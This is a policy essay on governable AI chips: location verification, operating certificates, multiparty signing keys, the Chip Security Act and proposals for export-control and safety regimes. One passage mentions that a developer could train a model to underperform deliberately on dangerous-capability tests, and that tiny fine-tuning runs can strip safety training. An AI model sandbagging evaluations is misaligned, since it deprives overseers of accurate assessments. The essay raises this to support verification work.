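A training licence binds only the developers who apply for one, and an export ban has no effect on chips a state already owns. Designers of governable chips want to close both gaps. Some of the features they propose would report where a chip is or what it is computing, so inspectors could rely less on the owner's word. Others would slow or stop the chip if the owner broke the rules. A regime could then act against a state within weeks, rather than wait years for its hardware to go out of date.

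### What the features would do

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't easily make it seem nearer. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the method gives only a broad area, tens to hundreds of miles across. An owner can also take a chip offline, but officials would then know which chip to investigate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network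 of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data, so limits on linking chips together would make these runs harder. A 2024 RAND study by Kulp and colleagues described a "fixed set" design, in which chips would communicate at high speed only within a group authorised in advance. One version would keep traffic outside the group below a gigabyte a second. A university could still use its small group at full speed, but a buyer who collected hundreds of small groups would struggle to combine them.

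Better training methods have weakened the case for bandwidth limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one distributed run synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes, which a link limited to one gigabyte per second could transfer in 20 seconds. Pausing that long every 38 minutes would take up less than 1 percent of the running time. It is unclear whether these methods can work for frontier models, which are far larger, but a one-gigabyte-per-second limit would probably not stop anyone from training a mid-sized model.

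Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about what it has run. The H100 already contains a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. It can also prove to an outsider which software is running. In principle, a developer could use this to show that a particular model got a particular score on a safety test, without handing over the model.

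*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor", a second chip that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes between them. A sealed enclosure would hold both chips and erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into one statement, for example that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact figure.

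They could also encrypt a model's weights so that the model would run only on approved chips, with its safeguards in place. A spy who stole the weights would not have the key to decrypt them.

Some dangerous changes to a model take so little computing that a compute meter would hardly register them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites experiments in which ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing undid a model's safety training. Test scores can also mislead, because a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose in tests for dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues think their hardware could plausibly verify that no such training had taken place, but they say this would be very difficult without exposing the developer's secrets.

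### An operating certificate from issue to expiry

An operating certificate is a digital file that lets one chip run for a limited time or perform a limited amount of computing. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), prepared with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls it an "operating license" and compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

Suppose a data centre installs a new AI chip. The manufacturer has built in a security module that holds the issuer's public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The module generates a random number, and the data centre sends the number and the chip's identifier to the issuer. The issuer looks up the chip's owner in the registry, checks that the owner is in good standing and signs a certificate. The certificate names the chip, repeats the random number and sets an allowance.

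The module checks the signature, the identifier and the number. It rejects a certificate for another chip because the identifier is wrong, and an old certificate because the number has changed. If everything matches, the chip runs while the module counts down the allowance. The owner asks for a new certificate before the allowance runs out. If the issuer refuses, the chip slows down or stops when the allowance reaches zero. Under the "offline licensing" scheme in the RAND study, the chip would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance.

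The chips do not need a permanent internet connection. Gomes points out that a military base or factory without internet access could receive its certificates by physical delivery. The issuer cannot stop a chip immediately, because refusing a new certificate takes effect only when the current one expires.

The allowance could be a date or an amount of computing. A date requires a clock that the owner can't turn back, while an amount requires a reliable count of operations and would run out sooner on a busy chip. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. If the owner could run it at full speed, it would use up the same allowance in 36 days.

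Shorter certificates limit how much computing an owner can do after ceasing to cooperate. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often chips might have to install an update to keep working, and would let the interval change with circumstances. The 10²⁶ FLOP example run from earlier sections takes about 32,000 H100s and 90 days. With three-month certificates, an owner who stopped cooperating just after a renewal could finish that run as the chips shut down. With monthly certificates the owner would need about 96,000 chips, and with weekly ones about 410,000. But shorter certificates also make honest owners more dependent on the issuer, since a two-week failure at its office would stop every chip on a weekly certificate.

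The circuits would be small. One design spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and each able to disable a piece of essential logic. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this transistor budget tight, because payment cards have needed extra circuitry to resist attack. A single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect, but the whole scheme then depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip.

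### Who holds the keys

If the US Commerce Department signs every certificate, the certificates are an American export control that lasts for the life of the chip. Under multiparty approval, the chip would instead hold the public keys of several governments and accept a certificate only if enough of them had signed it. Washington alone could then neither authorise a training run nor stop a foreign data centre.

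Suppose five governments each hold a key and the chip requires three signatures. Any three governments can approve a request or block it, since the other two can't supply enough signatures on their own. In general, if n governments hold keys and k signatures are required, it takes k governments to approve a request and n − k + 1 to block it.

| Signatures required, out of five | Governments needed to approve | Governments needed to block |
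|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 5 | 1 |

Under unanimity, each government has a veto. Vetoing a new frontier training run would leave things as they are, but vetoing the renewal of ordinary operating certificates would shut down chips that hospitals and banks are using. Buyers already fear one government having that power, and unanimous renewal would give it to each of five. It would make more sense to require few signatures to keep existing chips running and more to start a very large run.

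*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) addresses the same problem with a baseline set of rules that would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights.

Requiring fewer signatures also makes renewal more reliable. If each of the five governments independently had a 10 percent chance of failing to sign in time, a renewal that needed three signatures would succeed 99 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent if all five had to sign. Requiring more signatures, however, improves security. A thief with a 10 percent chance of stealing any given key would obtain at least three of the five less than 1 percent of the time. But real governments don't act independently. If three of the five were close allies who always voted together, the other two would have no influence under a three-signature rule, so the choice of key-holders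 matters at least as much as the number.

Nobody has built a prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists open questions, including how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what happens when one of them doesn't respond. Changes in membership would be another difficulty. If the keys are permanently built into the hardware, a chip made in 2030 will always be controlled by the governments that held keys that year. If a software update can replace the keys, whoever controls the updates can expel a member, so updates would need several signatures too.

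The signatures would mean little if the chip's designer had left a hidden way around them. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that governments could review an existing design together, or develop a new one in which every choice needs a stated reason. If rival blocs couldn't cooperate on either, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 percent. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps one inside another.

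Factories would also need watching. Aarne and Petrie would place representatives of each major bloc at the production sites and have specialists examine about one finished device in every 1,000. The chance of picking at least one rigged device would be 1 percent if a batch contained ten, 63 percent if it contained 1,000, and close to 100 percent if it contained 32,000. Sampling would therefore protect well against a secret frontier training run on rigged chips but poorly against theft of a model, for which a single compromised device may be enough.

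### Easier exports for secure chips

Chipmakers have little commercial reason to add features that restrict their customers. The proposals mostly address this by offering chipmakers better access to export markets.

CNAS proposes introducing the features in stages through export licensing. In the first stage, chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling would receive an update to their built-in software that adds an early form of operating certificate, tied to the terms of the export licence. Manufacturers would then make the chips tamper-evident, so that occasional inspections could reveal interference. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections. The Commerce Department would use a chip's security features to decide where it could be exported, and another agency would pay outsiders to find flaws in those features.

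To get companies to do the research, CNAS suggests that the department promise future market access to those that build specified features. The department could, for example, agree not to extend controls to new countries, or relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. CNAS also wants Washington to agree on standards with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, because the few countries that help make the most advanced chips could together ensure that all of those chips had the features. It mentions international agreements on large training runs as a later use for the features. The talks it proposes are with supplier states and like-minded allies, which leaves out most of the countries that would have to use these chips.

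According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the RAND study found that the H100 can already count its operations and verify that its built-in software is genuine. Nvidia designed the chip's security features to protect cloud customers who share a machine, and they don't protect the processor from physical attack. RAND concluded that such mechanisms need more research before anyone can trust them on chips in an adversary's possession.

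The memo on conditional export controls, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, drafts regulation based on the market incentive. Burga proposed cutting the Diffusion Rule's licence-free limit from about 1,700 H100s a year to 200 in countries that BIS trusted less or suspected of diverting chips. The old limit would still apply to chip models that earned a "High Security" certification. Officials would certify each model once, and could revoke the certification if someone found a way around its security features.

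The security goals would take effect on different dates. Starting sixty days after publication, a chip could qualify by letting BIS and the exporter verify its location. After ten months, it could also qualify by having a built-in limit that made it much less useful for prohibited work, for instance when its operating certificate expired. In both cases, tampering would have to be costly or leave evidence. Manufacturers would have to prove that their features worked, because BIS lacks the staff to test them.

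At the memo's prices, the 1,500 extra chips would bring in about $37.5 million a year in sales per customer. The lower limit would also make smuggling more work. To get 32,000 chips in one year, a smuggler would need 160 shell companies with a limit of 200 chips each, compared with 19 with a limit of 1,700.

BIS has since withdrawn the exemption that the memo would have amended, so the draft text is obsolete, but the idea would fit the present rules quite well. Four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) were also on Burga's list, and BIS could offer them easier licences for chips with proven security features.

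Gomes calls for a "safety-conditioned export framework" on similar lines. Manufacturers that built auditable, tamper-resistant modules into their chips would gain wider market access, and governments could check how owners used the hardware wherever it went. Gomes proposes three starting rules. Training runs above a threshold would produce a signed record, the most capable models would run only on identified hardware so that nobody could copy them unnoticed, and chips would check in at regular intervals. Missing a check-in would restrict a chip's capabilities but not shut it down immediately. Regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur would check compliance for their own members.

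Gomes thinks that chips with built-in limits and reporting would somewhat constrain even adversaries that used them. But Burga would not send them to China or Russia, since a determined state might defeat any feature. Burga's caution seems right for the chips of the next few years, because the features have had little testing against such attackers.

Unlike conditional supply, these designs reward the chipmaker for what it builds, not the importing state for how it regulates. A country could buy only certified chips and still let its developers train untested models on them. Under Gomes's starting rules, the chips would record this but not prevent it. A compute safety regime would therefore still need the domestic laws described earlier, though built-in features would help other governments check whether a country enforced those laws.

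### What exists in 2026

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists its ratings for the features discussed here.

| Feature | Available or close | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Software on current chips, in the near term | Hardware that strongly resists tampering |
| Limits on linking chips | Limits on cluster size outside the chip, in the near term | Limits inside the chip, which are speculative |
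| Operating certificates | Early versions built on existing security features, in the near term | Off-switches that withstand a state, which need research and new chips |
| Counting FLOP | Counters on the H100, made for debugging | Meters that an owner can't alter, which need research and new chips |
| Attestation of workloads | Checks on a single processor | Proof covering a whole training run, which needs research |
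| Approval by several parties | Nothing | A prototype; the whole idea is speculative |

These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Still, it is fairly clear that the features that are nearly ready would help an exporter trace smuggled chips, while the features a treaty between rivals would need, such as reliable meters and proof of what happened in a training run, are years away.

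The gap in attestation is a particular problem for overseeing frontier training runs, which use thousands of processors. The trusted execution environments on AI chips did not yet cover workloads spread over many processors, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. A regulator could therefore verify a small safety test much sooner than a frontier training run.

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds another four years for the new chips to become common enough. If companies started in January 2027, the chips would become common enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The same author roughly estimates that the suppliers' hold on advanced chipmaking could weaken by about 2032 or last until 2036. If it weakens by 2032, the chips would become common enough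 around the time suppliers lost the power to require them, or later.

A chip's owner can tamper with it in private for years, so no feature will be completely secure. How much this matters depends on the owner. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will give up if cheating costs more than complying. A state has specialist laboratories, but an attack that needs days of expert work on each chip is impractical for tens of thousands of them. A flaw planted at the factory would affect a whole production run, which is why Aarne and Petrie put so much emphasis on supervising manufacture. For states, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a standard close to that of nuclear inspections, under which tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

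### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring the most mature of these features. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad, as Eastland reports. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government when they had credible information that chips had reached prohibited users. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the department would study further safeguards against misuse and theft.

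The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. By early December it was set to be in the final version of the defence bill, which both chambers still have to pass.

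Nvidia has changed its position on chip tracking. An industry group it belongs to had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggests that this could meet some of the lawmakers' concerns. The announcement came in the week that Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, so it is better evidence of political pressure than of customers' wishes, but it does make it hard to argue that tracking can't work.

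The act would let the US government see where a chip was but not what it was computing, and by these accounts it would not require operating certificates. Its main value to a compute safety regime would be practical experience with tracking chips on a large scale. The US would hold the information, so other members would have to negotiate access to it.

### Other suppliers and the fear of an off-switch

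If American chips report on their owners and rival chips don't, some buyers will choose the rival chips. CNAS warns of the "de-Americanization" of supply chains, and rebuilding.tech warns that foreign companies might redesign their products without American parts. Both argue that broad export bans already cause this, and that secure chips would let Washington replace some of the bans with narrower rules. Burga's scheme would still let buyers have 200 ordinary chips a year without a licence.

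The other reply is that buyers of leading-edge chips have no other supplier to turn to as long as all the main ones adopt the same standard. This is persuasive for a company that wants to train a frontier model in 2027, but much less so for a ministry that wants to run an existing model and could manage with slower Chinese processors. Gomes adds that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to many national ones, which is plausible but does little to reassure buyers.

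Buyers' fear of an American off-switch is harder to answer. Gomes cites Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allies from using the chips, and Jai Vipra's argument that governments could use such controls to shut down computing they found inconvenient. The IAEA, by comparison, can't shut down a nuclear reactor remotely. The US letter to Anthropic has made the fear more reasonable, because a government that can cut off foreign users of a model might do the same to users of its chips.

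If a buyer saw a 5 percent chance each year that Washington would refuse to renew its certificates for political reasons, the chance of a refusal over five years of a chip's life would be about 23 percent. Doubts about delivery lowered the value of membership in the earlier calculation of when a state would join. With operating certificates, similar doubts would continue after the chips arrived.

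CNAS replies that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or back doors. That addresses spying but not a refusal to renew, which would happen openly. Gomes's safeguards are more relevant. Several parties would have to authorise any restriction, auditors could read a permanent log of every action, the rules would lapse unless members renewed them, and civil society groups could challenge decisions. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source. Their hardware could also work without outside control, with the owner alone setting the rules and using the chip only to prove claims to others.

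The reporting features are therefore easier to defend than the off-switch, because revealing a chip's location or signing a record of a training run can embarrass the chip's owner but can't shut down a hospital's computer system. Enforcement would be slower, though, because other governments would have to respond to a violation by diplomatic or commercial means while the run continued.

Multiparty keys could also bind the supplier, which none of the export rules do. If a chip needed three signatures out of five and the buyer's region held two of the keys, Washington could not cut that region off unless every other key-holder agreed. Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which a state gets access to a leading developer's model on its own secure chips and the developer can't later withdraw that access. Such commitments would be more credible than a promise from a government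 that may lose the next election. But the United States would have to let foreign governments hold keys to chips that American companies design, and the Chip Security Act, as reported, gives them no such role.

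## Who may join, who decides and what members receive

Governments must agree on who belongs to the regime and how to settle disagreements before they can share the keys to a chip. Most proposals name the founding members and describe what members would receive, but leave out how members would vote.

O'Keefe would build *Chips for Peace* around the United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90 percent of the chip supply chain's value. He would admit most other states that accept its three commitments on regulation, benefit-sharing and export controls. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement needs a smaller core. He thinks active participation by the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough, because the key companies are there. Other states would gain access by joining and meeting the safeguards.

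*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, which the European think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote for Italy's 2024 G7 presidency, proposes an International Compute Governance Consortium (ICGC). The G7 countries would help to found it, all countries could join, and the members would govern it together.

The consortium would use information from two programmes to write standards, but it could not refuse anyone chips. The Centre leaves that power to a possible later organisation. Under the first programme, owners of large computing clusters in member states would tell a Global Compute Registry where each cluster is, how much capacity it has, who used it and for what. The second would study the economic, social and environmental effects of how computing power is distributed, and set the thresholds above which training counts as high-risk.

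The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The table compares it with the other three designs. "Inference capacity" means chips reserved for running finished models.

| Design | Founders | Test for joining | Who decides | What members receive | If a member breaks the rules |
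|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace* | United States and democratic allies | Accept all three commitments | No voting rule | A choice of model access, inference capacity, technical help or cash | Expulsion, with loss of frontier hardware and software |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Five supplier states | Join and meet the safeguards | Participating states, with no voting rule | Large purchases of the newest chips, and help with skills and computing | No large chip purchases until it complies again |
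| ICGC | G7 countries | Open to all countries | Members jointly, with no voting rule | Shared data and standards | No power over chip supply |
| 2025 draft treaty | United States and China | Accept limits on training, research and chips | A council of the two founders, which can expand | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then disruption of its AI projects |

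Only two of the five supplier states, the United States and Japan, belong to the G7. The ICGC would therefore start without the governments that host ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix. Their absence hardly matters for a body that collects data, but if its members later wanted to make chip supply conditional on safety, they would have to recruit those three governments first.

### How members would vote

Unanimity protects every member, but it becomes harder to reach as a group grows. Suppose each member independently has a 2 percent chance of objecting to any proposal. A group of 42, the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement, would pass 43 percent of proposals, while a group of five would pass 90 percent. A single member that objects to everything would block every proposal in either group. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026), Russia has vetoed updates to Wassenaar's control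 list since 2022.

The 2025 draft treaty keeps the council small so that few governments have to agree before the rules can change. The council could then respond quickly to new technology, but most members would have no vote on rules that bind them.

Under majority voting, importers could lower the safety standard or order sales that a supplier thought dangerous. If the five suppliers and 45 other states had one vote each, the suppliers would hold only a tenth of the votes. A supplier could still refuse to ship, whatever the voting rule, so the rule matters most for decisions that suppliers can't make by themselves, such as what the standard requires and whether a state has met it.

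O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the more powerful members from acting alone, and early, strong representation for the states that would receive benefits. One way to do both would be to require a majority of suppliers and a majority of importers for each decision. With five suppliers and 45 importers, for example, at least three suppliers and 23 importers would have to agree. Importers could then block new conditions aimed at them, and suppliers could block sales they considered unsafe. Under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, an international body instead judges each state's laws, and the suppliers decide whether to sell.

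In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis draws on the Wassenaar talks and doubts that governments would accept much formal authority. He expects them to refuse a binding agreement and to deny the United States the kind of veto that members of COCOM, the Cold War embargo committee, had. He thinks a political agreement with shared norms and a common control list could still work. In the Wassenaar talks, the United States let the Dutch chair the plenary, the Norwegians the group on guidelines and the Germans the group on the list, which built support even though everyone knew the initiative was American. This advice is useful for starting a regime, but an importing state that had put its AI industry under outside safeguards would want a firmer guarantee of chip supplies than a political promise.

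### Proposals for a successor to COCOM

A core group of suppliers would most likely start with a new export-control club, and several American experts have designed one. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, and Emily Weinstein made an early case for one in "COCOM's daughter?", an article in the trade journal WorldECR (2022). After Russia invaded Ukraine, US allies changed their laws to control goods that were on none of the existing international lists, something they had previously said their laws didn't allow.

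Wolf and Weinstein wanted a group of "techno-democracies" to make the change permanent. Russia belonged to three of the four existing export-control regimes and in 2022 chaired one of them, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The existing regimes also had no mandate to deal with China's attempts to dominate key industries or with commercial technology that governments use to abuse human rights.

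To join, a state would need laws that let it control unlisted goods and restrict sales to particular countries, buyers and uses, and it would have to spend more on enforcement. In return, members would remove export-control barriers to trade among themselves, and most US extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to exports from their territory. The second benefit would matter a good deal to a country like the Netherlands, given its dispute with Washington over ASML. In another article, Wolf and Weinstein accepted that a new regime might take many years to create, and suggested that allies first agree what legal powers and resources an export-control agency needs.

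BIS created a similar incentive with its September 2024 licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, which needs no treaty or vote of existing members. A safety regime could likewise grant easier access to states with equivalent rules for frontier AI. This would be much quicker than negotiating a charter. But BIS alone decides which controls are equivalent and can reverse its decisions, so the other suppliers would have to recognise the same countries before a buyer could rely on easier access.

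Experts disagree about how many countries should join. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, a response to the US rules of October 2022, recommends a coalition broader than Wassenaar that includes Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which all have important chip industries. Members would share information, notify each other of exports in advance and check buyers around the world. According to the paper, when China launched a national chip project in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive machines before US officials had finished discussing whether to license American ones.

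Lewis prefers a small membership, like that of the early MTCR, which admitted only states that made the technology and shared political principles. He is probably right about controlling supply, because states that don't make the technology would get a vote but add no leverage. A safety standard calls for wider membership, because importers have to write it into their own laws and will resent rules they had no part in making. In the nuclear system, these tasks belong to separate bodies, a small suppliers' group and an agency that almost every country has joined. Belfield's plan divides them the same way, which seems better for chips too.

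The most recent of these proposals, published in Just Security, is a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking machines. Its members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would direct the State Department to agree on shared objectives with allies for controls across the whole chip supply chain, including chemicals. Trade agreements could reward countries that cooperate. Taiwan, for instance, has agreed to write the US foreign direct product rule into its own regulations as part of a deal that gives it better access to the American market.

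The threat would come from the MATCH Act. Just Security cites as a precedent a 1951 US law under which countries could lose all US military, economic and financial aid if they let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc.

All these clubs, and the 2024 licence exception, serve security and economic aims, and occasionally human rights ones. None would require a member to regulate its own AI developers for safety. A safety regime could build on such a club's members, lists and habits of cooperation, but governments that joined to restrain China would have to agree to safety duties of their own.

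### Whether the suppliers would stay together

Even willing allies may lack the legal powers they need. However, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) found that allies can generally restrict specific chips and machines even if they aren't on an international list. The Dutch did so in 2023 under an EU provision on public security and human rights, and Japan used a law from 1949.

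The allies can do little beyond that. None has a real equivalent to the US foreign direct product rule. EU governments have no list of barred buyers, so they must use sanctions to block sales to a particular company. Japan has a list, but it covers only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Allied controls on how buyers use goods that are not on control lists are similarly narrow.

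Conditional supply would require governments to use these laws in a new way. Once a machine is on a control list, an official has to approve each sale and could in principle refuse one to a state that fails its safety audit, but the refusal would need a legal ground. A European government might argue that badly regulated frontier AI threatens public security. That would stretch the public-security provision, which gives the prevention of terrorist acts as its example, and an exporter could challenge the refusal in court.

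CSIS also describes how companies can avoid a country's export controls by moving production abroad when those controls stop at its border. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies then legally moved production of the chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. A toolmaker facing a safety embargo could likewise move production to a non-member state.

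Delay is another weakness. Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until months later. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking machines, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A state that expected to lose its certification could stockpile in the same way, unless deliveries stopped as soon as the formal complaint began.

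CSIS says that political will and enforcement staff matter as well as legal powers. The Dutch and Japanese governments found the powers they needed in existing legislation once they decided to act.

Cost strongly influences that will. Sojun Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven losses its controls impose on allied economies. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose three supplier states each gain 6 from a joint control and lose 2, 5 and 9 in sales. Together they gain 18 and lose 16, so the control is worth having. But the third state is 3 worse off and has a reason to leave. If the first state, which is 4 better off, paid it 3.5, all three would gain.

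South Korea is a likely candidate for such a payment. In *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF urges Seoul to keep dual-use technology from China and expects better access to allies' markets to gradually offset the lost exports. That delay is a problem for the South Korean government because its companies would lose the sales immediately.

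American companies have borne costs too. Shares in Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research fell more than 18 percent after the October 2022 rules, according to CSIS's paper on a new multilateral regime. Park adds that disagreements in the Trump administration over selling Nvidia's H20 to China have made US policy look less credible. A Japanese minister would struggle to defend Japanese companies' lost sales while Washington was considering whether to let Nvidia keep its Chinese customers.

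A safety regime could cost supplier states less than the present controls, because their companies could sell to any state that met the standard. The benefit would be greatest if the states that refused were small buyers. If a large market stayed outside, the companies would lose about as much in sales as they do now.

European governments have further reservations. Lewis warns that Europeans do not share the aim of preserving American technological dominance, and advises against leading with it. Just Security reports that the Dutch also fear Chinese retaliation. Regulations issued in April 2026 let Beijing forbid companies operating in China from obeying foreign rules it considers unjustified, so ASML could break Chinese law by following American law.

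Chatham House, a British institute, argues that controls work only if an alliance and a shared structure bind the countries that apply them, because buyers can exploit the gaps between national rules if each country acts alone. The institute also notes that American and Chinese companies dominate AI infrastructure, so controls last only while the US or Chinese government is willing to maintain them.

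Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led preparations for the AI summit in France, called for a world AI organisation to set binding standards, a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. Belfield also mentions reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. With a research programme that large, Europe could bargain harder for a vote in any regime. European governments would probably support a regime with shared standards and benefits more readily than another embargo directed from Washington.

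### Pax Silica

The United States has already assembled a broad coalition around the AI supply chain, on quite different terms. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, organised the coalition, called Pax Silica, to secure the materials, machines, energy and money that AI development needs. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, writes in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) that 15 countries had signed its declaration by June 2026 and that Taiwan had endorsed its principles through a separate arrangement. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January.

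Fedasiuk calls it a "coalition of capabilities", in which countries contribute what they have. The contributions he lists include Qatari capital, Israeli engineering, assembly in the Philippines and money from Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The flagship project is a chip plant planned in Israel under a 99-year lease.

He describes no safety condition for joining. He expects some partners to cooperate on standards that show where online content comes from, or on teaching people about AI, but this cooperation would not be required of members or meant to control the risks of frontier models. He openly favours the project but concedes that the coalition could disappoint if its plants are never built or if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

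Pax Silica shows that governments with little else in common will join an American-led group that offers investment and a place in the supply chain. A compute safety regime that offered similar benefits might also attract members. But countries that had already received those benefits without regulating frontier AI would have less reason to accept safety rules in exchange for them later. If the United States wanted to add such rules, it would do better to attach them to new projects than to renegotiate the original terms.

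### States outside the supplier core

American proposals for the Gulf states, India and Malaysia are mostly based on American interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended treating India, Israel and Poland better than the Diffusion Rule did, and using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) advised Washington to keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop the two countries overtaking the United States in computing power.

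The governments concerned would see these offers differently. What follows is an inference from their circumstances, not a statement of their policies.

**The Gulf states** have money and energy to offer. Belfield expects they could resent a regime that limited their chips because they lacked effective rules for frontier AI. They could fix that by passing a law. The limit CNAS recommends would be harder to accept because it depends on how much computing power the United States has, so a Gulf state could meet every safety requirement and still be constrained by it. Before joining, its government would reasonably ask for a written promise that compliance removes the limit.

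**India** has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it has long called discriminatory. It would probably judge a chip regime by the same standard, asking whether American developers face the same inspections as Indian ones. It might also prefer a body in which it has a seat from the start. The Centre for Future Generations suggests working with the G20, which includes India, to widen participation in the ICGC.

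Many of the new data centres in **Malaysia** serve foreign companies. Under a safety regime, Malaysian officials would be expected to supervise foreign tenants who might train frontier models there. In return, Malaysia would want a clear way to get off the BIS list of high-risk countries. Singapore's reaction to the November rule suggests that Malaysia's neighbours also want a predictable supply of chips.

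Malaysia might also need help to build a competent regulator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that an international body could help countries meet its standards and so widen their access to advanced AI. Such help would make the admission test fairer to states that are willing to regulate but lack trained staff.

Separate deals with Washington could weaken the regime's appeal to all of these governments. A bilateral deal counts as another outside source of chips in the earlier calculation of when a state would join. Suppose allied chips are worth 10 to a state, the burden of complying is 4, and a bilateral deal provides 80 percent of the chips' value without safety rules. Joining then adds only 2 in chip value, which is 2 less than the burden of complying, so the regime would have to offer shared benefits worth more than 2 to attract the state. Carnegie's better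 terms for India might make sense as foreign policy, but they would make a safety regime harder to build unless they came with the same safety conditions.

### Haves, have-nots and the offer of benefits

Belfield concedes that critics could attack the Secure Chips Agreement, as they have attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for allowing only some states to have a dangerous capability. The treaty explicitly recognises five states with nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Belfield's chip rule is formally more even-handed, because American companies would face safeguards too, and any state that complied could import chips and train frontier models.

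In practice, few states could use that right. Belfield writes that a frontier training run will cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue. For most states, the value of membership therefore depends mainly on its other benefits.

Countries would still have unequal power over decisions. The 2025 draft treaty would stop large training runs everywhere, including in the United States and China, which removes the usual complaint about double standards. But those two countries would begin with sole control of the council. A poor country might find that harder to accept than an unequal distribution of chips, because it could not vote to change the arrangement.

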